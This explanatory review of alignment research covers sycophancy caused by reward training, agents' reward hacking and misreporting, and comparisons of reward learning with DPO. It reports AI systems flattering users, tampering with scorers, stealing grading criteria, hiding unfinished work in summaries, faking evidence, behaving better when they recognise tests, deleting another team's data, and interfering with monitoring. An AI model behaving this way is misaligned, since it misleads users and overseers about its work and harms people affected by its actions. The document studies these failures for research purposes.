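If $p = 0.3$, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\beta = 1$, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. If correction earns more reward on average, $\Delta$ is negative and agreement falls. A model that almost never agrees with the false belief hardly changes, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero.

To test this, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

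These questions had known answers, so vagueness was not the cause, but it does complicate the remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Beliefs about trivia can be checked against a reference answer, but there is no reference answer for a user's belief that it would be wrong to forgive a sister.

They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since people may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on this kind of feedback, in the form of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI believes that the new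 reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The update did well on the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

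### What flattering advice does to people

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a personal conflict and ask others to vote on who was in the wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The forum had reached a clear verdict on these posts, so a lack of human agreement can't explain the failures.

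The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends, for instance by apologizing. They also rated the AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, according to a 2025 preprint of the study. Training on these quality ratings would therefore reward advice that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

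Two experiments with imagined conflicts found larger effects, but the non-sycophantic reply in these followed the forum's view that the person was in the wrong. The difference therefore includes the effect of criticism as well as flattery. All three experiments measured people's stated intentions immediately afterwards, not what they later did.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. Their longest study assigned 1,364 people to one of several AI styles or to no AI for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They did not spend measurably less time with others or become less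 intellectually humble. In a separate experiment, people blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. These results suggest smaller harms than Cheng and colleagues found, though the studies measured different outcomes.

When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice. A single preference vote combines these qualities, and training on such votes could give everyone the style that just over half of users wanted.

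*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was not unusually high in the separate category for ethics, so it does not simply follow how much people disagree about a topic. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships, and in all the conversations Claude heard only one side of the story.

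Anthropic then built training scenarios around the ways users push back. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic on relationship questions about half as often as its predecessor, and it improved in other areas too. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from these scenarios.

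### Copying human judgment

Imitation has an advantage when people are divided. A model that copied a hundred people's advice about the brother would recommend calling the police about 60% of the time, preserving the split that strong reward training erases. Imitation may also make a model less likely to flatter. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only to imitate good answers was less sycophantic than a version with RLHF.

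However, learning from human writing has not been enough to make models reproduce human verdicts. The 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested had all learned from large amounts of it, yet they sided with the poster in half the cases where the forum had not. Developers had also trained these models in other ways, so the study doesn't show whether imitation or later training was responsible.

Developers also have to decide whom to copy. For general advice requests, Cheng and colleagues compared the models with popular Reddit answers and professional advice columnists, which they acknowledge probably reflect American norms. A model that copied them perfectly would pass on those norms to everyone. Imitation also preserves disagreement only if the examples contain it. Olmo 3's Think model, which copied only two other AI models, lost most of the variety in its answers, even on contested values.

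### Written principles and public votes

Written principles let a developer overrule what raters like. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. It then uses the same principles to compare answers, and developers train on these comparisons. People can read and dispute a written principle more easily than they can a tendency hidden in thousands of ratings. But the developer still has to check that the model follows the principles, which OpenAI failed to do for sycophancy. The principles can also conflict.

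*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that developers should rely on prohibitions instead of positive preferences. It claims that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because a comparison can't fully separate better answers from more agreeable ones. Shapira and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since the reward models favoured correction on most questions. Prohibitions that rule out flattery still don't determine which of two acceptable replies about the brother is better.

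Another problem is deciding who should write the principles. Huang and colleagues gathered input from 1,002 people for Collective Constitutional AI in 2024, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues report that different groups prioritized conflicting values. Someone must then choose a rule for combining them, and the choice can change the result. Suppose 60 people prefer A and would each lose 1 unit of well-being if the model gave B, while 40 people prefer B and would each lose 3 units if it gave A. A majority vote selects A, but minimizing the total loss selects B, because people would lose 120 units in total under A and 60 under B. Ordinary comparisons don't record how much people would lose, and collecting more votes can't show which rule is fairer.

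Developers could avoid some of these choices by letting users adjust the model. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default could not capture every preference of its 500 million weekly users. Personalization works well for differences in taste, such as answer length, but less well for moral advice. A user who wants flattery could get more of it, and advice about a drunk driver also affects other people on the road.

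### Could any fixed specification be enough?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed statement of values can by itself keep AI systems reliably aligned as they become more capable and autonomous. This applies equally to reward functions, constitutions and learned preferences. The argument combines three older philosophical problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't establish what anyone ought to do. A rater might choose A out of conviction, a passing mood or a misunderstanding, and the recorded vote would be the same.
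- Some values have no common measure. Spizzirri takes this view from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If it is right, there are no correct weights for liberty and equality, however much data a developer collects.
- AI systems change the world for which people wrote the values. Consent might originally mean explicit approval, but users may come to approve things only because an AI has cultivated their trust.

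Spizzirri adds that the usual remedy for each problem runs into another. For example, a developer can keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into one score, but the system must still choose a single action, and data about people's choices can't establish which objective should take priority. Spizzirri concludes that the danger begins when a specification stops changing in response to its effects. Fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise. Whether a better alternative can be built remains an open question.

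One objection is that people with conflicting values also have to choose a single action, and so would any AI whose values kept developing. Berlin's view therefore gives no reason to prefer a changing specification to a fixed one. The case for change has to rest mainly on the claim that AI alters the world around it. Many moral questions are also not seriously disputed. A fixed rule against automatically siding with the user would probably have helped on the Reddit posts, where the forum had reached a verdict.

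The GPT-4o update is also a counterexample to the idea that responsiveness is enough. OpenAI changed the model in response to fresh user feedback, including thumbs-up ratings, and the model got worse. OpenAI could recognize the problem because it judged the model by a standard that didn't depend on those ratings. Spizzirri could reply that a thumbs-up is too crude to count as real correction. That seems right, but then the source and quality of the feedback matter at least as much as whether the specification keeps changing.

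Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including with AI, so developers should also govern how their systems change what people want. After three weeks, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family. If a developer then asked them what kind of advice they preferred, their answers might partly reflect the AI's influence.

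## Do AI agents cheat more when the score is visible or when the work is hard to check?

AI agents that write software or run experiments usually have goals that are partly clear and partly vague. A program can check whether an agent's code passes a set of tests, but not whether the agent did everything its user wanted or described the work honestly. Two reports seem to disagree about where such agents misbehave most. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found far more cheating on tasks where the agent could read the scoring code. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes the most trouble on tasks that programs can't easily check.

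### When the agent can read the scoring code

METR found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks, and in roughly 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a collection of AI research tasks such as making a training program run faster. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. It typically cheated by tampering with the scoring or retrieving a stored answer.

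METR suggests three explanations for the higher rate of cheating on RE-Bench. The model could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider doing so. RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and models cheat more on harder versions of the same text games. Finally, METR ran the two collections of tasks with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and work over many steps. Programs scored both collections, so the results don't compare clear goals with vague ones.

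METR also searched for cheating differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the tasks where they had found cheating. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so an AI monitor picked out runs for staff to review. For this difference in method to explain the whole gap, the monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the cheating on HCAST. That seems unlikely, because the monitor found four of the five known cases in a check on another model's RE-Bench runs.

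Researchers can test the effect of visibility by hiding the scoring code and keeping the task the same. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), alters the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written task. An agent can then pass only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing. But an agent that can't see an altered test is very unlikely to pass it by accident, so this result shows that visible tests make cheating possible, but not that they make agents more inclined to cheat.

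Some agents try to obtain a scorer they can't see. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes two cases from METR's later work. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents recreate complex programs without access to the original code. Its methods included elaborate attempts to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. Hiding the score removes the easiest form of cheating, but a capable agent may still look for another way to cheat.

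### Telling the agent not to cheat

If o3 cheated because it misunderstood what people wanted, clearer instructions should have helped. METR tried four additions to the instructions for a RE-Bench task, with 20 runs for each version. It counted a run if the model's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
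| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With so few runs, even the difference between 95% and 70% could be chance. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its exploit was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding may explain part of the cheating there.

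A software engineer later ran one of the same tasks ten times, and an AI judge found cheating in every run. Cheating did not decrease when the engineer added that the model had to do its own training, or rewrote the whole prompt with more detailed requirements. It fell to three runs in ten when the engineer warned that cheating would lead to disqualification, but returned when the engineer presented the task as a colleague's request. The samples are small, but o3 seems to have cheated for some reason other than an incomplete description of the goal.

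Instructions don't fully prevent cheating in newer models either. Greenblatt notes that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when the instructions clearly prohibited it. A warning may also prevent only the exploits it describes. To test this, Efroni (2026) extended the planted-shortcut method of Hack-Verifiable TextArena to realistic coding and command-line tasks. The prompts in the resulting benchmark, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, reveal different amounts about the shortcuts. Developers can't list exploits that nobody has thought of yet, so they need to know how well general warnings work.

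Agents also learn from one another what counts as success. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. In another experiment, agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

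An accepted cheat can act as part of the specification because it shows agents what the grader will allow. But this can't be the whole explanation, since most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% later cheated on a new problem with no record of other agents' work, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

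### Overselling on large, vague tasks

Greenblatt reports that AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, stopped early, skipped parts of the work and presented incomplete results as finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult, outside routine software engineering or hard to check with a program. The report is based on Greenblatt's own experience, not a controlled study. Greenblatt often gives agents very difficult tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, which probably makes these problems more common than in ordinary use.

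In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent's summary presented the old code as deliberately kept for compatibility with earlier versions. The agent did not admit the failure until Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change.

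Another agent was setting up computers with a script that reported errors, but it told Greenblatt only that the task was done. A third built a set of test questions that accidentally gave away part of their answers. It showed a neatly formatted sample without comment, but identified the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. In these cases the agent could describe the failure accurately but did not do so unprompted.

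An AI reviewer can catch many such problems, but the first agent's write-up sometimes misled the reviewer. An agent that cheated and overstated its results could look better to a reviewer than one that achieved more. Greenblatt tried checklists, repeated reviews and software that would not let an agent stop until it said the work was complete, but agents sometimes said so falsely. Greenblatt estimates that measures tailored to each problem solved one problem about 80% of the way and another about 50%, but they also slowed the work.

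Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning with poor grading of hard-to-check tasks. For example, suppose a grader deducts three points for any failure it detects. An agent that attempts a difficult part of the task and visibly fails 40% of the time loses 1.2 points on average. An agent that silently skips that part loses only 0.6 points on average if the grader detects 20% of omissions. Training would then favour silently skipping it.

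The parts that agents skipped fit this account, because they were usually difficult to do and hard for a program to check. But we would also expect a less capable agent to fail on these parts. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is often unclear how much of the behaviour comes from misalignment and how much from lack of ability.

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least stop being one of the main obstacles to using AI agents, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. These predictions concern tasks that push future models as hard as Greenblatt's tasks pushed the models of that time. Greenblatt thought similar misalignment would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

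### Why both reports can be right

The two reports mostly describe different behaviours. METR looked for exploits of a scoring system, which are easier to find when the system is visible. Overselling works best when the reader can't easily check what the agent did. Most large software projects offer opportunities for both, because they combine automatic tests with requirements that no test covers.

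One of Greenblatt's clearest examples of cheating came from a task with a number to maximize. Several agents worked on it separately, and one cheated to get a much better score. Another agent then merged their approaches and described the differences, but did not clearly point out the cheating until Greenblatt asked. The measurable goal created an incentive to cheat, and the cheating went unnoticed for a while because the second agent failed at the vaguer task of writing an honest summary.

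Task difficulty could increase both behaviours, and neither report controls for it. RE-Bench may be harder than HCAST, and Greenblatt's tasks were often near the limit of what the agents could do. Greenblatt also saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but had started giving agents more tasks that encourage cheating around when Opus 4.6 came out.

Cheating is also often easier to detect when a task has a numerical score. On RE-Bench, an impossibly high score gave METR a reason to inspect a run. An incomplete research report has no such warning sign, so a count of proven exploits will tend to miss failures on vague tasks. METR expects agents to find equivalents of these exploits when no program computes the reward, because training can then reward agents more for convincing the judge than for doing what people want.

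### What larger studies count as misbehaviour

Larger studies provide better evidence than individual reports, but their rates measure different things. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) examined leading models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including internal ones. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

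*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented 44 incidents and found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. One agent presented a fake screenshot of a web application as evidence that it had finished. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then made its own estimate less precise to avoid looking suspicious. Evidence like this can hide a failure even when a task has a checkable result.

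The 16% figure is a share of successful runs, so it can rise simply because tasks are harder, as the hacked share of accepted outputs can. Some other studies instead report a share of all runs or of user sessions. Rogero summarizes several of them, including a June 2026 report by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and *Measuring Coding Agent Misalignment in the Wild* (2026) by the AI research organization Transluce. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

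| Study | What defined success | What counted as misbehaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Checks on long tasks | Hacking the evaluation or other cheating | 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Tests that contradict the written task | Passing the tests | More common in more capable models, except Claude models |
| Cursor | Fixing bugs in SWE-bench Pro | Retrieving a known fix instead of working one out | 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes |
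| UK AISI | Finding a hidden string in a simulated computer system | Trying to get around the task's rules | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, across five models |
| Transluce | Users' requests in real coding sessions | Lying about success or weakening monitoring | Nearly 2% of transcripts had severe cases |

The Cursor result depends heavily on what counts as success. An AI auditor examined 731 runs and judged that most of the successful fixes came from finding an existing solution. A user with a broken program might be glad of that, but it counts as cheating here because SWE-bench Pro is meant to measure whether an agent can solve the problem itself, and the tests can't distinguish a copied fix from an original one.

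Success was much more clearly defined in AISI's tests, where the agent had to find a particular string of characters in a cybersecurity exercise and each task had explicit rules. All five models still tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest.

Asking an agent about its behaviour is not a reliable check either. UK AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Models sometimes admitted what they had done but said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In Greenblatt's experience, by contrast, direct questions usually produced accurate answers.

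Transluce's study is especially relevant to overselling because its evidence comes from people's actual work. Its 2% figure covers only severe cases, defined as flagrant or highly consequential, and the overall rates of overselling and weakened monitoring were higher. The figure isn't directly comparable with AISI's rates, because users' sessions include many routine requests, while AISI's tests consisted of offensive cybersecurity tasks.

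The studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which measures reward hacking in long coding projects, found that more capable models cheat less overall. *ImpossibleBench* and Cursor found that they cheat more, except for Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* and GPT models in Cursor's study. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests tool-using agents, found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. Greater ability can help an agent succeed honestly, but also help it find an exploit when it gets stuck.

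In 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's study, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit, often as a legitimate way to solve the problem. A grader who sees only the final answer would miss this evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all the leading models they tested exploited specifications across both coding and non-coding tasks, with the highest rates in Grok 4.

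### The newest models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. The rates below for the Claude models and Grok 4.7 come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

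| Model | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so differences in how clearly people specified the tasks can't explain this range. Differences in training probably can explain it, although the tracker doesn't isolate their effect. An average can also hide cheating concentrated in a few scenarios, since a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%.

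Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers tampering with a score, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing boundaries. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Free space is easy to measure, but the requirement not to disrupt other people's work is easier to leave out.

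Low cheating rates may also partly reflect an agent's ability to recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%.

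This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. In a larger unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two have the same score on Gray Swan's tracker. Some of Fable 5.2's solutions looked honest at first because it wrote false descriptions of them, giving numbers that differed from those in its code.

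Test recognition is a concern with GPT-6.2 Astra too. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with a new model, which reports more signs that Astra recognized when it was being evaluated. Its 0.8% rate may still be accurate, but it may not hold in ordinary use.

The GPT-6.2 models also show that models can improve on cheating while getting worse at honest reporting. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An agent that makes an honest attempt but doesn't mention a serious obstacle may score well on a test for cheating,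 yet its user can still wrongly believe that the task is complete.

### Safety training that stays in chat

Training can teach a model to favour what the grader rewards over what people asked for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training o3 to believe different things about what users and developers wanted and what the grader rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader when human instructions conflicted with it, and that this tendency grew as training progressed.

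Later safety training doesn't necessarily remove such habits from an agent's work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the training had not directly taught it to do any of this.

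The researchers then applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts, after which the model behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it took actions over many steps. A model can do well in this kind of safety training by learning to behave well only in conversations, much as an agent can complete CoinRun's training levels by learning only to run right. The researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this result, but it does show that good behaviour in chat is weak evidence of how a model will behave as an agent with access to code and tools.

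More varied safety training reduced the problem, and so did inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to violate instructions, and the cheating no longer spreads to other misbehaviour. Later work found gaps in this protection, and researchers don't fully understand why it works.

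Developers could instead penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, but METR warns that this also rewards cheating in ways the monitor can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring program, then fixing them. This is practical when a program computes the reward, but a person or another AI may grade a long research report, and a developer can't fix that grader's blind spots by changing a few lines of code.

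## When does learning a reward beat copying examples or optimizing preferences directly?

Reward learning usually gives better results than DPO, which can use the same human comparisons but skips the separate reward model. In theory, DPO should do at least as well. A reward model learns only from the comparisons, so its scores for new answers can't add information about what people want, and fitting it may lose some. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why reward learning does better in practice.

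### Two routes that should end in the same place

They first proved that both methods produce the same policy under idealized conditions, just as RLHF and DPO gave the same odds for the 60:40 vote on advice about the brother. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum at every stage and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards. When training uses a reference model, the proof also assumes that the network can represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of comparisons.

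The researchers then tried both routes on Reddit summaries, using Pythia, a family of small open models. For the first, they trained the policy on human comparisons with ordinary DPO. For the second, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked them, and the researchers trained the policy on the best and worst of each set. They used DPO's loss and the same settings for both, so the routes differed only in their training pairs. GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. The win rates below come from a later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

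| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Imitation, then two passes of DPO | 52.2% | |
| Imitation, then reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Imitation, then DPO, then reward model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Using the reward model beat DPO by about 6 points from the same starting point. It also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons, by almost 10 points for the smaller model.

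### Why the detour helps

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for why learning a reward can beat DPO and found each incomplete. It is unclear what a model could gain from training on its own recent answers, because the reward model that labels them was trained only on the old data. The gap remained when both methods used the same penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a difference in how well they limit drift does not fully explain it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the results, which is evidence against the idea that extra pairs make the best policy easier to find even if they contain no new information.

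Reward models might also make better use of varied data. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the imitation model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose between them. A reward model fitted to this data still improved the DPO-trained policy. But when training started from the imitation model, using the reward model only roughly matched DPO, so the source of the comparisons does seem to matter. Finally, reward models might be better at judging unfamiliar answers. They were, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining because they started from the same network and data.

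They favour the generation-verification gap as the explanation. Judging a route through a maze only requires knowing that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A few comparisons might be enough to learn the first but not the second. Similarly, a reward model only has to score a finished summary, whereas DPO in effect has to learn how promising each next word is, given everything that could follow. If neural networks learn simple rules from less data, a reward model will tend to find a simple rule that fits the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best by some simple rule, so it needs less data than DPO, which searches all policies.

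One result suggests that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When a 6.9-billion-parameter model wrote several summaries and a reward model picked the best, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model did about as well as a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Enlarging the model that wrote the summaries did improve them.

### Removing the advantage on purpose

If this explanation is right, the reward model's advantage should disappear on tasks where checking an output is no simpler than producing it. The researchers created two such tasks with the smaller model.

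In one experiment, the researchers made summaries easier to write by limiting them to two words. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and judged the results. Adding a reward model after DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% on full-length summaries.

In the other, they made checking harder by replacing general quality with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference. The models never saw the references, so a perfect reward model would have had to memorize one for every post, and a model that had memorized them could write them out. The reward model lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352. A second pass of DPO raised it to 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

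Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations are possible. With two words to vary and little randomness in the sampling, many of the 25 summaries of each post may have been nearly identical, which would leave little to learn from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model lacked information it needed, as did the reward models that never saw the passage in Wen and colleagues' reading task. That could make any reward model useless, even if the underlying rule is simple.

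The reward model helped with the general quality of summaries, which has no formal criterion, but not with ROUGE-L, which is a fixed formula. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on how easily a model can learn to judge the output, which differs from how precisely people can define success.

The advantage over DPO should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because DPO would then have enough data to learn the policy directly. In a separate test by Swamy and colleagues, however, the lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they used larger shares of a set of about 93,000 comparisons. They expect a larger lead on long tasks that require planning, such as those given to agents, but did not test this. When different people's preferences combine into a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, no single reward can represent them.

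### DPO against PPO in conversation and code

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, on tasks ranging from open-ended conversation to programming contests. It also evaluates repeated DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and DPO then trains the model on the labeled answers. Repeated DPO is close to Swamy and colleagues' reward-model approach.

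| Task and measure | Imitation | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to a released model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition problems solved | 3.9% | | 3.7% | 9.1% |
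| CodeContests problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows use a model with 7 billion parameters, and the other rows use a model with 34 billion. For APPS, a problem counts as solved if any of five programs passes the tests. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs and submits ten.

In conversation, PPO's lead over DPO was modest. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time, DPO's better 30% of the time, and the rest as ties. DPO did worst on CodeContests, where a program can check the outcome. After one pass through pairs of correct and incorrect programs, the model often wrote meaningless fragments of code. A precise criterion doesn't help much if training never applies it to what the model currently writes. But repeated DPO did check the model's own programs on APPS and still scored below imitation, so checking them wasn't sufficient either.

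In the programming rows, PPO received the test results directly, so these rows compare DPO with a verifiable reward, not a learned one. PPO needed careful tuning. An early version with small batches solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as imitation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, imitation slightly beat PPO at every level of APPS, for example by 30.0% to 29.4% on introductory problems. A model may need to be larger before it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

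DPO's results also depended heavily on its data. In the safety task, 55.4% of its answers were safe when it started from a model trained on unrelated instructions. First training that model to imitate safe answers from the preference data raised this to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe, and then pairs in which both were safe, raised it to 95.8%, although removing the safe pairs made the answers less helpful.

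### Over-optimization without a reward model

DPO can show the same decline that Gao and colleagues measured in RLHF, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of drift penalty. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well.

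With a weak penalty, the policy often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was less affected. In the traffic simulations, by contrast, larger networks did more damage. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of pushing them further and further apart, declined less than the other methods. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not prevent the decline.

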